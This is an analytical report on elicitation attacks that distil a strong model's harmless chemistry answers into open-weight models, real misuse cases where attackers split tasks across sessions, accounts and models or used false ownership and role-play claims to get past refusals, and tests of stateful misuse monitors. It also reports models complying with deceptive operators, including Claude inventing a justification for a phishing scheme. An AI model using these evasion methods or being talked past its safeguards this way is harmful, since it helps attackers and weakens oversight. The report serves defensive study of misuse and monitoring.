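An attacker who uses the strong model to train the weak one in advance doesn't need to keep an account afterward. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this approach on chemical weapons tasks in January 2026 and later presented the work at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

The method is a form of *distillation*, which means training a less capable model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models. In the harmful variant, called an *elicitation attack* in the paper, the attacker collects harmless answers from a filtered strong model in a field related to the harmful task. The attacker then uses those answers to train an open-weight model that does not refuse requests. This model gets better at the harmful task, although its training material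 never mentions that task.

### Measuring the gap

The paper measures how much of the difference between the two models the training closes:

share of the gap recovered = (trained − weak) / (strong − weak)

Each term is a model's score on the harmful task. Suppose the weak model scores 2.0 before training and 2.8 after, and the strong model scores 4.0 with its safeguards circumvented. Training recovered 0.8 of the 2-point gap, or 40%. The share is negative if training lowers the weak model's score, and it exceeds 100% if the trained model outscores the strong one.

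A share of 40% means that the model recovered 40% of the gap, not that it succeeds at 40% of tasks. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the size of the gap. On one task, the paper's figures imply a gap of only about 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 8, so recovering 40% would raise the score by about half a point. The team weighted tasks equally when averaging the shares and left out any task on which the strong model wasn't clearly better.

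### What the harmless answers added

The experiments used eight tasks from Anthropic's earlier tests of its filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strong model in most experiments. Training on its harmless answers recovered 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B, the best result among four open-weight models, and 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four.

Two baselines tested whether the strong model was necessary. In one, each weak model trained on its own answers, similar to earlier experiments in which a weak model consulted a copy of itself. In the other, each weak model trained on open chemistry textbooks. The amounts of text were roughly similar, but the baselines produced small gains at most, and the textbooks made Llama 70B slightly worse (−4.6%). Rewriting the textbooks as questions and answers didn't help either (−1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points).

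The baselines show that Llama needed more than extra practice or basic chemistry. The paper also takes them as evidence that public data is not enough, but that conclusion is too broad, because the textbooks were at high school and undergraduate level and other public sources might work better.

Training also worked better than putting the answers in the prompt as examples, which recovered at most 17.5%. That comparison is only approximate because the two experiments differed in other ways.

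It is less clear what the model learned. The team checked whether Llama's answers to four tasks contained a correct overall method. After training, the share that did rose from 0% to 11% on one task but fell from 23% to 0% on another. When the researchers supplied a correct method, the trained model was generally at least as good as the original at using it. Training therefore seems to have improved the model's general skill in chemistry while adding some facts and erasing others. The gains were mostly smallest on the weapon-making tasks, which arguably matter most.

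### Stronger models and more data

Llama improved with each successive Anthropic or OpenAI model that supplied the answers. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, it recovered 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, not to Opus's own. That figure is an average, and one task raised it considerably by recovering about 180%. If the average covers all eight tasks, the other seven averaged about 56%.

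This trend is worrying because attackers can benefit from it without inventing anything new. But the experiments used the same weak model throughout, while the strong models improved. The best open-weight models are now much better than Llama 3.3, and the experiments don't show how much these newer models would gain from the harmless answers of today's strong models.

Training on more answers also helped, but some tasks stopped improving after 500 answers, while three kept improving up to 10,000. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues write that a significant gain requires roughly 1,000 answers.

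The data experiment is less reliable than the others because it didn't control answer length, and longer answers tend to score higher. Kaunismaa and colleagues estimated that on one task, an increase from 4,000 to 8,000 characters could by itself look like a 44% recovery. They kept answers to similar lengths in the main experiments but ran this one before introducing those controls.

### Closer fields and harmful data

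The next table compares training sets that the team made in similar ways with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard errors for the harmless sets are about 3 to 5 points.

| Subject of the answers | Share of the gap recovered by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| Practical work in a different branch of chemistry | 7.4% |
| A different branch of chemistry in general | 11.2% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| The relevant branch of chemistry, without the most relevant practical work | 28.6% |
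| The most relevant practical work, harmless examples only | 33.7% |
| Chemical weapons other than those in the test | 50.9% |

The gain fell quickly as the training subject became less related to the tasks, so defenders might need to restrict only a narrow field. The drop also suggests that Llama learned more than Claude's style, since the answers in other fields had a similar style and length but helped much less. The result for biology is misleadingly high because one of the eight "chemical" tasks was mainly about a biological weapon.

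Refusals and filters keep the attacker from collecting harmful answers, which lowers the recovered share by about a third, from 50.9% to 33.7% (last two rows). They can't remove the remaining gain, because harmless and harmful chemistry require many of the same skills, and the weak model still learns those skills from the strong model's harmless answers.

A reduction of a third probably understates the total value of safeguards, because the harmful training set left out the weapons in the test. An attacker with an unprotected strong model would have no reason to leave them out. The attacker could also skip the training and ask the strong model directly, which would close the whole gap by definition. The comparison therefore measures how much safeguards reduce what a model learns from related material, rather than how much they reduce misuse overall.

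The researchers had no version of Claude without safeguards, so they used a jailbreak to collect the harmful answers. If the jailbreak had made Claude less capable, the harmful data would have been worse and the safeguards would have looked less useful. On 20 harmless chemistry tasks, Claude scored slightly higher with the jailbreak (2.85) than without it (2.75), so this probably wasn't a serious problem.

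A more capable strong model can also cancel out the protection. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus produced a larger gain than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two training sets were made differently.

In the paper's test, stricter filtering made the strong model much less useful to ordinary chemistry users without measurably reducing Llama's gain from training on its harmless answers. An experimental Claude system with very sensitive classifiers refused 99.92% of the team's original harmless questions, including very basic ones. The team still obtained about 4,000 harmless answers from it by other means. Llama recovered 49.0% of the gap after training on them, compared with 47.2% after training on answers from a similar model without the classifiers.

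### Grading plans that nobody can test

Nobody could responsibly test the plans in a laboratory, so these results depend on the grading method. Earlier work used a *keyword rubric*, which counts how many expected technical terms an answer contains. Kaunismaa and colleagues developed an alternative in which a language model compares each answer with reference answers, one part of the task at a time, and judges which would work better. The 38.8% result comes from this method, while the rubric gave 61.5% for the same training.

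Besides planting mistakes in good answers, the team tested the graders by asking chemical weapons experts to compare 120 pairs of answers.

| Test | Keyword rubric | Comparison method | Preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% | not tested |
| Agreement with experts on the better answer | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| Correlation with the strength of the experts' preference | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

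The rubric's 75% is only 3 points higher than the result of picking the longer answer (last column), and with 120 pairs that difference is well within chance. The rubric was worse at predicting how strongly the experts preferred one answer.

A further test used published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemistry. These contained about 40% of the rubric's keywords, no more than Llama's answers did, while Claude's contained 82%. The comparison method ranked the published procedures first, then Claude and then Llama. The rubric's keywords came from other models' answers, so it rewarded answers that resembled what those models usually write. This may be why it showed such a large gain for Llama, which had just trained on Claude's answers. (The published procedures were unusually difficult, so the test probably exaggerates the rubric's faults.)

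The comparison method is clearly better, but it still missed more than a quarter of even the most obvious planted mistakes, and one wrong detail can ruin a chemical procedure. If the trained Llama model makes more of these undetected mistakes than Claude does, the true recovery is below 38.8%. The 88% from the expert test also may not apply exactly to the main experiments, because the method compared two answers directly in the expert test but scored each answer against references in the main experiments.

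Other studies of written plans have the same problem. The 10.5% figure doesn't apply to the expert-written biology rubrics that Russinovich and colleagues used, but the consultant's contribution of 7.8 points there is small enough for missed mistakes to matter. Expert review would help, but the 120 chemistry comparisons cost more than $20,000.

### Later evidence

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no replications of the chemistry experiments and no published replies to them. The team's slides list biology as an open question because it may depend more on specific knowledge.

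*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained strong models on benchmark questions, then trained smaller models on the strong models' answers to unrelated tasks. The smaller models improved on GPQA, a test of advanced science, even when their training data was only number sequences. This supports the idea that models can pass on ability through material on another subject, but the researchers had deliberately trained the strong models on the test, which makes this a rather different case.

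*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found small models learned coding and defensive security better from a strong model's exact reasoning than from summaries of it. Hiding the reasoning may therefore make a strong model's answers less useful for training. But it wouldn't prevent the attack in the chemistry experiments, which worked with ordinary answers.

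### Training beforehand or consulting during the task

During a consultation, the provider can refuse any piece of the harmful task that reveals the task's purpose. If the attacker instead trains a weak model on the strong model's harmless answers, the provider sees no part of the harmful task. Even a monitor that linked every request would find only many harmless questions about one field.

Asking many similar questions can still look suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Individual prompts could look innocent, but the pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. However, those companies wanted to copy Claude's general abilities, and even the smallest campaign involved over 150,000 exchanges. Most of the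 chemistry experiments used only about 5,000 answers, which a legitimate education company or research group might also request.

It is also possible that no provider receives all the questions. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned that the companies spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection.

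A provider has to intervene while the attacker is still collecting answers. Anthropic caught one of the three campaigns before the company behind it released the model it was training, but new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected in such campaigns by around 90% to 99%. Detection can take time, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, traced the activity back to the first week of July. Someone who needs only a few thousand answers could finish much sooner.

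If the provider later cuts off the attacker's access, an orchestrator that relies on the strong model keeps the answers it already has but must do the rest alone. A trained model is unaffected because it runs on the attacker's computer without the provider. The attacker can also share it with people who have never had an account, and use it for tasks nobody had in mind during the training. Cutting off access only prevents the attacker from collecting better answers when a stronger model comes out.

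Consultation also has an advantage for the attacker because it provides help with the exact problem the weak model has encountered, which training on related material may not cover. The published figures don't show which method is more effective because they measure different things. Gemma-4-31B's 57% recovery with GPT-5.5 was a share of hacking puzzles solved, while Llama's 38.8% was a share of a difference in scores for written plans.

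Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could vet customers before giving them access to advanced scientific help. Vetting would suit this attack better than a filter that judges each answer, because it would happen before the attacker starts collecting answers. But it would also burden the many people who have ordinary reasons to ask about chemistry.

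## What reports of real misuse show

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and the models. AI companies and security firms have also published reports of real misuse, and many of the people involved split up their work. But in these reports, "splitting" can mean giving all the pieces to one model, spreading them over separate sessions or accounts, or using several models.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

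Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, but *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security research group Talos, uses attackers' own records. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex save a record of the user's prompts on the user's computer. Talos studied records that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), and the hackers had mostly used closed models.

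Cisco Talos call the collection significant but don't give the total number of attackers or sessions. The cases vary a lot in size. One covers 64 sessions, while another covers two long sessions in which the assistant took more than 4,200 actions. The researchers picked cases to show the breadth of what they found. Attackers who expose their own logs are probably less careful than most, and these logs come mainly from tools that rely on cloud services, so attackers who run everything privately may be missing. The study is good evidence that certain methods work, but it can't show how common they are.

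One of those methods was to split risky work across several sessions and files, which Talos judged an effective way past the models' safeguards. The study gives no success rate for this method and doesn't compare it with making the same requests whole. Simpler methods also worked. One of the most common was to falsely claim ownership of the equipment under attack, which the models often accepted without checking. Other attackers described their work as a hacking competition, or stored a blanket authorisation in the assistant's memory so it applied to every later session.

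These false claims are a different problem from decomposition. In one case, a model described a bulk email scheme as "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were his own former users. The model reversed its assessment and invented an explanation for the evidence against him. It already had the information it needed to refuse, so better training could in principle have prevented this mistake.

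The clearest example of splitting was Hephaestus, a network intrusion toolkit that the security firm Oasis Security analysed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Its operators set up more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, and no agent had the full objective. Cisco Talos found almost no sign of refusals, and the operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. They also worded the instructions neutrally, so splitting may not fully explain these results. The number of agents also doesn't show that the operators combined several models, because a dozen agents can all run on the same one.

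Another attacker, a Spanish-speaking operator, did use two models while looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, and the operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the operator's agent then copied an app's database, which contained records of over 1,300 users.

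The operator replaced the refusing model with the uncensored one instead of combining the two, so this case resembles the laboratory pattern only superficially. Talos doesn't describe the operator collecting harmless answers from the first model to use with the second. If the uncensored model could do the whole job, the refusing model's uplift may have been close to zero. The refusal delayed the attacker somewhat but didn't prevent the attack.

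### How much the attacker's skill matters

Talos found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could achieve. Novices produced tools that worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. One operator with little understanding of programming got a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tool, and after that the operator had to argue for each repair. Skilled attackers built far more capable systems. Skill should also matter when splitting a task across models, since someone has to divide the task and notice when an answer is wrong. The orchestrators in the Microsoft experiments differed widely in how well they did this.

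An analysis of Anthropic's data seems to suggest the opposite. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account for risk, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score.

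Both findings could be right, because they concern different things. The risk score measures how worrying an account's activity is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, while Talos looked at what the attackers ended up with. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, and these may not be typical. They concluded that the most dangerous attackers stood out by how they organised the model's work over many steps, which is arguably a skill, even if it isn't one that security analysts usually measure.

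### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of splitting. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

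The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents didn't have the wider context. The software tracked the attack and combined results from many sessions. The group therefore split its work across sessions of one model. Anthropic describes no second model, though it could observe only the use of Claude.

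Splitting was probably not enough by itself. Anthropic writes that "the key" was role-play, in which the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They would have had little need for this story if every piece had looked harmless. Some pieces involved trying stolen passwords or sorting stolen data, which is acceptable only with the owner's consent. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of the false story and the splitting, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The campaign resembles DecompBench more than the planted-flaw experiment, because the same model also carried out the harmful steps.

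The campaign's sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests and performed several operations per second, which indicated that software was running the attacks. Claude also received far more data than it produced in text, which suggested the same thing because a person asking for advice would have received more explanation.

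The investigators could reconstruct so much because Claude had carried out most of the attack. If the attackers had used a private model for the planning and the openly harmful steps, Anthropic would have seen only the remaining technical questions, and would probably have had much less reason to investigate them.

The campaign also shows that combining the pieces can be difficult. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. They could test a password by trying it, but checking still took effort, and Jones and colleagues' definition of misuse doesn't include that effort.

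### Work spread over sessions and accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, provides the most direct evidence that splitting weakens a model's safeguards. In one case, an Iranian user developed spying software through free Claude accounts registered to 16 single-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks and continued it in later, smaller sessions.

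This comparison is useful because the user and the overall aim stayed the same. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller requests, so the size of the effect is unknown. The user may also have become better at wording requests. As in the espionage case, one company's models received both the harmless-looking pieces and the openly harmful requests.

Anthropic found similar behaviour in four cases of weapons development, in which users divided their work among many sessions to hide what they were building. One group, based in Yemen, wanted software to guide rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a usable weapon. The users in all four cases already had relevant expertise and hardware,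 so their results don't show what a novice could achieve by splitting a task.

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is closer to the laboratory pattern. A Russian-speaking malware developer used several ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT, the strong model in this case, refused direct requests for malicious software, so the developer asked for components that also have legitimate uses. ChatGPT supplied many of the parts, and the developer probably assembled them elsewhere.

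OpenAI couldn't verify what happened outside its service, so it is unclear what happened next. A compliant weak model could have assembled the parts, but so could the developer, whose requests often showed detailed knowledge of Windows. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the developer abilities that public sources couldn't, which suggests that any uplift came mostly from saving time.

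The number of accounts can also be misleading. OpenAI described a group of Korean-language accounts that each did one kind of work, such as adapting browser extensions or setting up servers. The group might have been trying to hide the larger project, but it could equally have been a team dividing up its work. Anthropic reported that a single hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

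The explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025 is much weaker evidence of deliberate splitting. Police said the man responsible had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said the answers contained publicly available information and that ChatGPT had warned against harmful or illegal activity. People normally look things up through a series of narrow questions, and police reported no sign that he had divided a larger request to hide its purpose or used a second model to combine the answers.

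### Attackers who used several companies' models

Attackers have used more than one company's models since at least early 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users, apparently from China, who had used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another US company in connection with a suspected surveillance operation. By October 2025, OpenAI was finding such cases more often. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described another case, a large Chinese influence programme, and Anthropic has since described several more. The table gives each model's role as far as the companies could establish it.

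| Operation | What the reporting company's model did | What other models did |
|---|---|---|
| Influence campaign, probably Russian | ChatGPT wrote prompts for videos | Video models apparently received the prompts |
| Chinese-language phishing group | ChatGPT drafted emails and helped with malware | The group looked into automation with DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't confirm any use |
| Chinese influence programme | ChatGPT edited status reports | Privately run Chinese models supported the wider programme |
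| Fake dating apps | Claude posed as people looking for a partner | A small model suggested replies for paid workers, and an image model made profile pictures |
| Chinese air-defence targeting software | Claude wrote and improved the software | A privately run model was connected to the software |
| Platform for biology researchers | Claude helped with requests it would accept | A competitor's model received requests that Claude would refuse |

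In several of these cases, the simplest explanation for using more than one model is that the models were good at different things. ChatGPT could write a prompt for a video, but the campaign needed another model to make the video. The operators of the dating apps gave the most deceptive work to Claude and more limited tasks to other models. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and at least 25,000 people talked to its invented characters. Its instructions looked like ordinary role-play, so the fraud was not visible in any single exchange. The operators hid the context from a capable model and did not need a less capable one to do the harm.

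Refusals played a larger part in the Chinese influence programme. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online, though they had attracted very little attention.

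The campaign evidently went ahead without ChatGPT's planning, but OpenAI doesn't know whether another model or a person took over the planning. ChatGPT did help with editing, which is useful to a bureaucracy but isn't the kind of hard technical step that makes a strong model important in the experiments. OpenAI knew about the programme's private models, which included DeepSeek and Qwen, mainly because the user had pasted descriptions of the programme into ChatGPT.

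The platform for biology researchers most closely matches the step where an attacker gives each model the work it will accept. It served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The developer added a system that sent sensitive requests to a more permissive competitor, and wrote a test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude's filters also blocked a funding application for one research project, but Claude later helped edit the project's results.

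Even so, Anthropic doesn't describe the competitor's model as weak, and the platform seems to have sent each request whole to whichever model would answer. The people who used the answers were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Another researcher, working on a dangerous virus, used only older or smaller Claude models because the filters on the better ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged the help from those models to be mainly clerical. Blocking the best models can therefore reduce uplift even when the user switches to another model, if that model is much less capable.

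### What the cases leave open

None of these cases clearly shows the full pattern seen in the laboratory, where a weak model finishes a task using a strong model's harmless answers. The malware developer obtained the harmless pieces, but nobody knows what assembled them. The Telegram operator had an unrestricted model, but it could apparently do the work without the other model. None of the companies measured uplift.

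This is only weak evidence that the pattern is rare. A company can study the traffic on its own service, but when an attacker successfully combines models, that traffic might consist entirely of reasonable technical questions. Companies are therefore least likely to notice the cases most like the experiments. Even when a company notices an operation, it may not know why the attacker chose a particular model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to criticise American AI policy. The influence programme OpenAI had exposed a few months earlier favoured Chinese models, and the company couldn't explain why these operators hadn't used them.

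Logs from attackers' own computers could in principle record the use of both models in a combination, as Talos's logs did when the Telegram operator changed models. To show uplift, investigators would also have to find out what the unrestricted model could do alone, for instance by running it on the same task. Companies could also compare their records of a suspected operation, but those records would leave out anything that ran privately.

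The published cases are also selected. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Even trends within a company's data are hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

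Attackers may also have had little reason to combine models so far. Falsely claiming ownership takes much less effort than building an orchestrator, and an attacker with an uncensored model that can do the whole job doesn't need a consultant. If developers train their models to reject false claims more reliably, splitting tasks could become more attractive, as Brown and colleagues' results with GPT-5 also suggest. Attackers' current habits are therefore a poor guide to what they would do if models were harder to deceive.

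## Tests of monitors that look across requests and accounts

Anthropic's investigators had to piece the espionage campaign together from many sessions while it was already under way. A *stateful monitor* is meant to make such connections automatically and sooner, by evaluating each request together with earlier ones from the same user or from many users. Researchers have tested several designs since 2025, mostly on simulated attacks and traffic, so the results are better for comparing designs than for predicting how well one would work on a real service.

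### What a single request gives away

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues first measured how much a detector could learn from one request. A weak model broke two sets of biology questions into pieces, one set that strong models consistently refuse and a set of WMDP questions that they almost always answer. The detector had to identify which set each piece came from. A parallel test gave it the same task with jailbreak prompts based on the two sets.

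The team scored the detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Pieces of split questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a small filter model from Meta, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard after training on examples of the same attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

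Even the trained filter put about one pair in four in the wrong order when the questions were split. The test conditions favoured the filter, since the same model had generated the training examples and the test requests.

The test is harder than ordinary filtering in one way, because the harmless pieces also came from questions about hazardous biology. This difficulty is realistic, since a provider most needs to distinguish attackers from people who work in the same field. The labels also depend on where a piece came from, so the same question is labeled harmless if it came from a student and harmful if it came from an attacker. No filter that reads only the question can classify both copies correctly.

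### Reading the whole conversation

The simplest way to add context is to read the rest of the conversation. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors, in which an inexpensive model rereads the conversation as it grows and estimates whether the requests so far add up to a harmful goal. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) retested this approach and several others, for a total of 17 configurations. Their benchmark has about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts, some with split tasks and some with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

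The next table shows results on split tasks for one monitoring model, Gemma 4. The last two columns allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without context | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| All the tasks so far, taken together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
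| Passages that another model selects from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

A flag counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that achieves the attacker's goal. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early flag still stops the attack, which makes these scores less worrying. But the early flags suggest that the monitors often reacted to a suspicious subject before there was much evidence of misuse.

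A monitor that saw one message at a time reached an AUC of 0.90 here, far above the 0.76 for split biology questions, probably because the agent in these transcripts carries out the whole task, including the openly harmful steps, as in DecompBench. A monitor would have much less to detect if a strong model only answered a weak model's technical questions.

Most of the monitoring models also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because nothing harmful happened. A provider might reasonably want to know about the attempt, but would gain little by interrupting a conversation its model had already handled correctly.

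### Remembering one user's requests

A monitor that keeps no record after a conversation ends can miss a task that continues in the next one. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same pieces of two harmful tasks in three ways. They counted an attempt as successful if it completed at least half of a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when all the pieces were in one message, 26% when the pieces arrived one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each piece went to a new session. The effect varied a lot between models, and separate sessions made no meaningful difference for two of them.

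Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that keeps a record for each user. The trained version of Llama Guard scores every request the user makes, in any session, and the system stores the highest-scoring ones, up to 30. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored requests from most to least suspicious and decides whether they form a pattern of misuse. If it flags the user, the service refuses that user's later requests. Storing the most suspicious requests rather than the latest ones preserves old evidence without making the language model read a long history of ordinary questions.

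The team tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. With the small trained filter as the final judge, the record raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging requests individually but much better at working out what several had in common. Llama 3 70B is an old model, and a current one might do better still. The monitor remained much less precise when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

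Isak and Dressman's monitor, also called Magnet, records what the model has produced for a user rather than what the user asked for. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model marks which components appeared in the model's output, and the system adds them to the user's inventory. Suppose an attack has four components. If one session produces the first, another the third and another the first again, the records combine like this:

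(1,0,0,0) OR (0,0,1,0) OR (1,0,0,0) = (1,0,1,0)

The user now has two of the four components. Repeated components and harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, and the system flags the user once the inventory covers a chosen share of any attack on the list. The false claims of ownership that worked well in the Talos cases should be less effective against this design, since they don't change what the model has produced. But the system can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components.

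The test had 336 scenarios, and the published percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories. If so, checking each session separately caught 75 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 harmless users, while Magnet caught 126 and wrongly flagged 6. The paper reports an F1 score of 61.0% for separate checks and 84.0% for Magnet. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct.

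Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. A simpler monitor, which picked out each user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together, caught 121 of the 168 attacks and wrongly flagged 7 users. The inventory monitor caught five more attacks, which is weak evidence that an inventory is better, especially as the attacks covered only two kinds of harm.

### Rare attackers and common false alarms

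Half of the users in that test were attackers. On a real service the proportion would be tiny, so a false-positive rate of a few percent would be much more serious.

Suppose that a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and that its monitor catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- correct flags: 80% of 100 = 80
- wrong flags: 1% of 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the service blocked everyone the monitor flagged, it would block about 125 innocent people for each attacker. Having staff review each flag for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008%.

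About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct in the test, but its false-positive rate was about 3.6%. By the same arithmetic, it would flag 75 attackers and almost 36,000 innocent people among the million users.

A second, more careful review can help a great deal. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrong ones, 72 attackers and about 100 innocent people would remain flagged. This works only if the review can tell attackers from innocent people where the monitor couldn't. A reviewer who sees the same legitimate but suspicious-looking project may well make the same mistake.

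AUC can't show whether a monitor is good enough for this purpose, because it averages over all thresholds and a provider can use only the strictest ones. The 10% false-positive rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed is reasonable for comparing monitors but not for running one. *TwinGate* (2026) calls a competing monitor practically unusable because its false-positive rate exceeds 10%.

### Linking requests from different accounts

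A record for each user is incomplete when one person spreads their work over several accounts. A monitor has to search by content to find related requests in the other accounts.

This is difficult because the pieces of one task may have little in common on the surface. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* gives the example of a robotics project with questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Standard search models look for similar text, so the researchers trained a small one to group questions that serve the same goal. For each new question, their system retrieves a few related past questions, and a second model judges them all together.

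On reworded questions, the trained search model found about 65% of the related pieces in its first ten results. The best standard model tested, which was more than 25 times larger, found 59%. Given five retrieved questions, the judging models recognised between 59% and 77% of the harmful cases, depending on the model.

One control in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* suggests that better retrieval would help little, although the paper concludes that it matters most. When the researchers gave the judging models five pieces that all came from the same task, the models recognised 62% to 78% of the harmful cases, only slightly more than before. Most of the remaining misses therefore seem to come from errors in judging the pieces rather than in finding them.

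Retrieval was less reliable in a larger collection. When the researchers searched 50,000 real user questions plus misleadingly similar ones they had added, the top result belonged to the right task for at least 88% of harmless questions but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones.

In 2026, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that searches across accounts while the agents are still working. For each new request, it goes through five steps:

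1. An ordinary monitor reads the request in its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An *embedding* model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations with similar content have similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the average list for each existing group, or *cluster*, of conversations. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
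4. The system stores the most suspicious conversations in each cluster, whichever accounts they came from.
5. If the request is suspicious, or if its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request. Otherwise the request goes through.

A cluster triggers the review in the last step only if its highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and several of its conversations are individually suspicious. A handful of moderately suspicious conversations can therefore trigger a review even if none would have done so alone. Comparing each request with clusters also takes much less computation than comparing it with every stored conversation. About 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay, because the slow review was rarely necessary.

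The simulated attacks had the same structure as the orchestrator experiments, with a weak open-weight model directing stronger GPT-5.2 agents through hard hacking puzzles. The monitor received only the GPT-5.2 agents' conversations, which the team mixed with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Ordinary monitor | Monitor with clusters |
|---|---|---|
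| 10 | Caught 75% with 2.7% false positives | Caught 81–87% with 2.4–3.1% false positives |
| 100 | Caught 55% with 1.5% false positives | Caught 66% with 1.5% false positives |
| 100, with looser thresholds | Caught 85% with 9.0% false positives | Caught 85% with 4.3% false positives |

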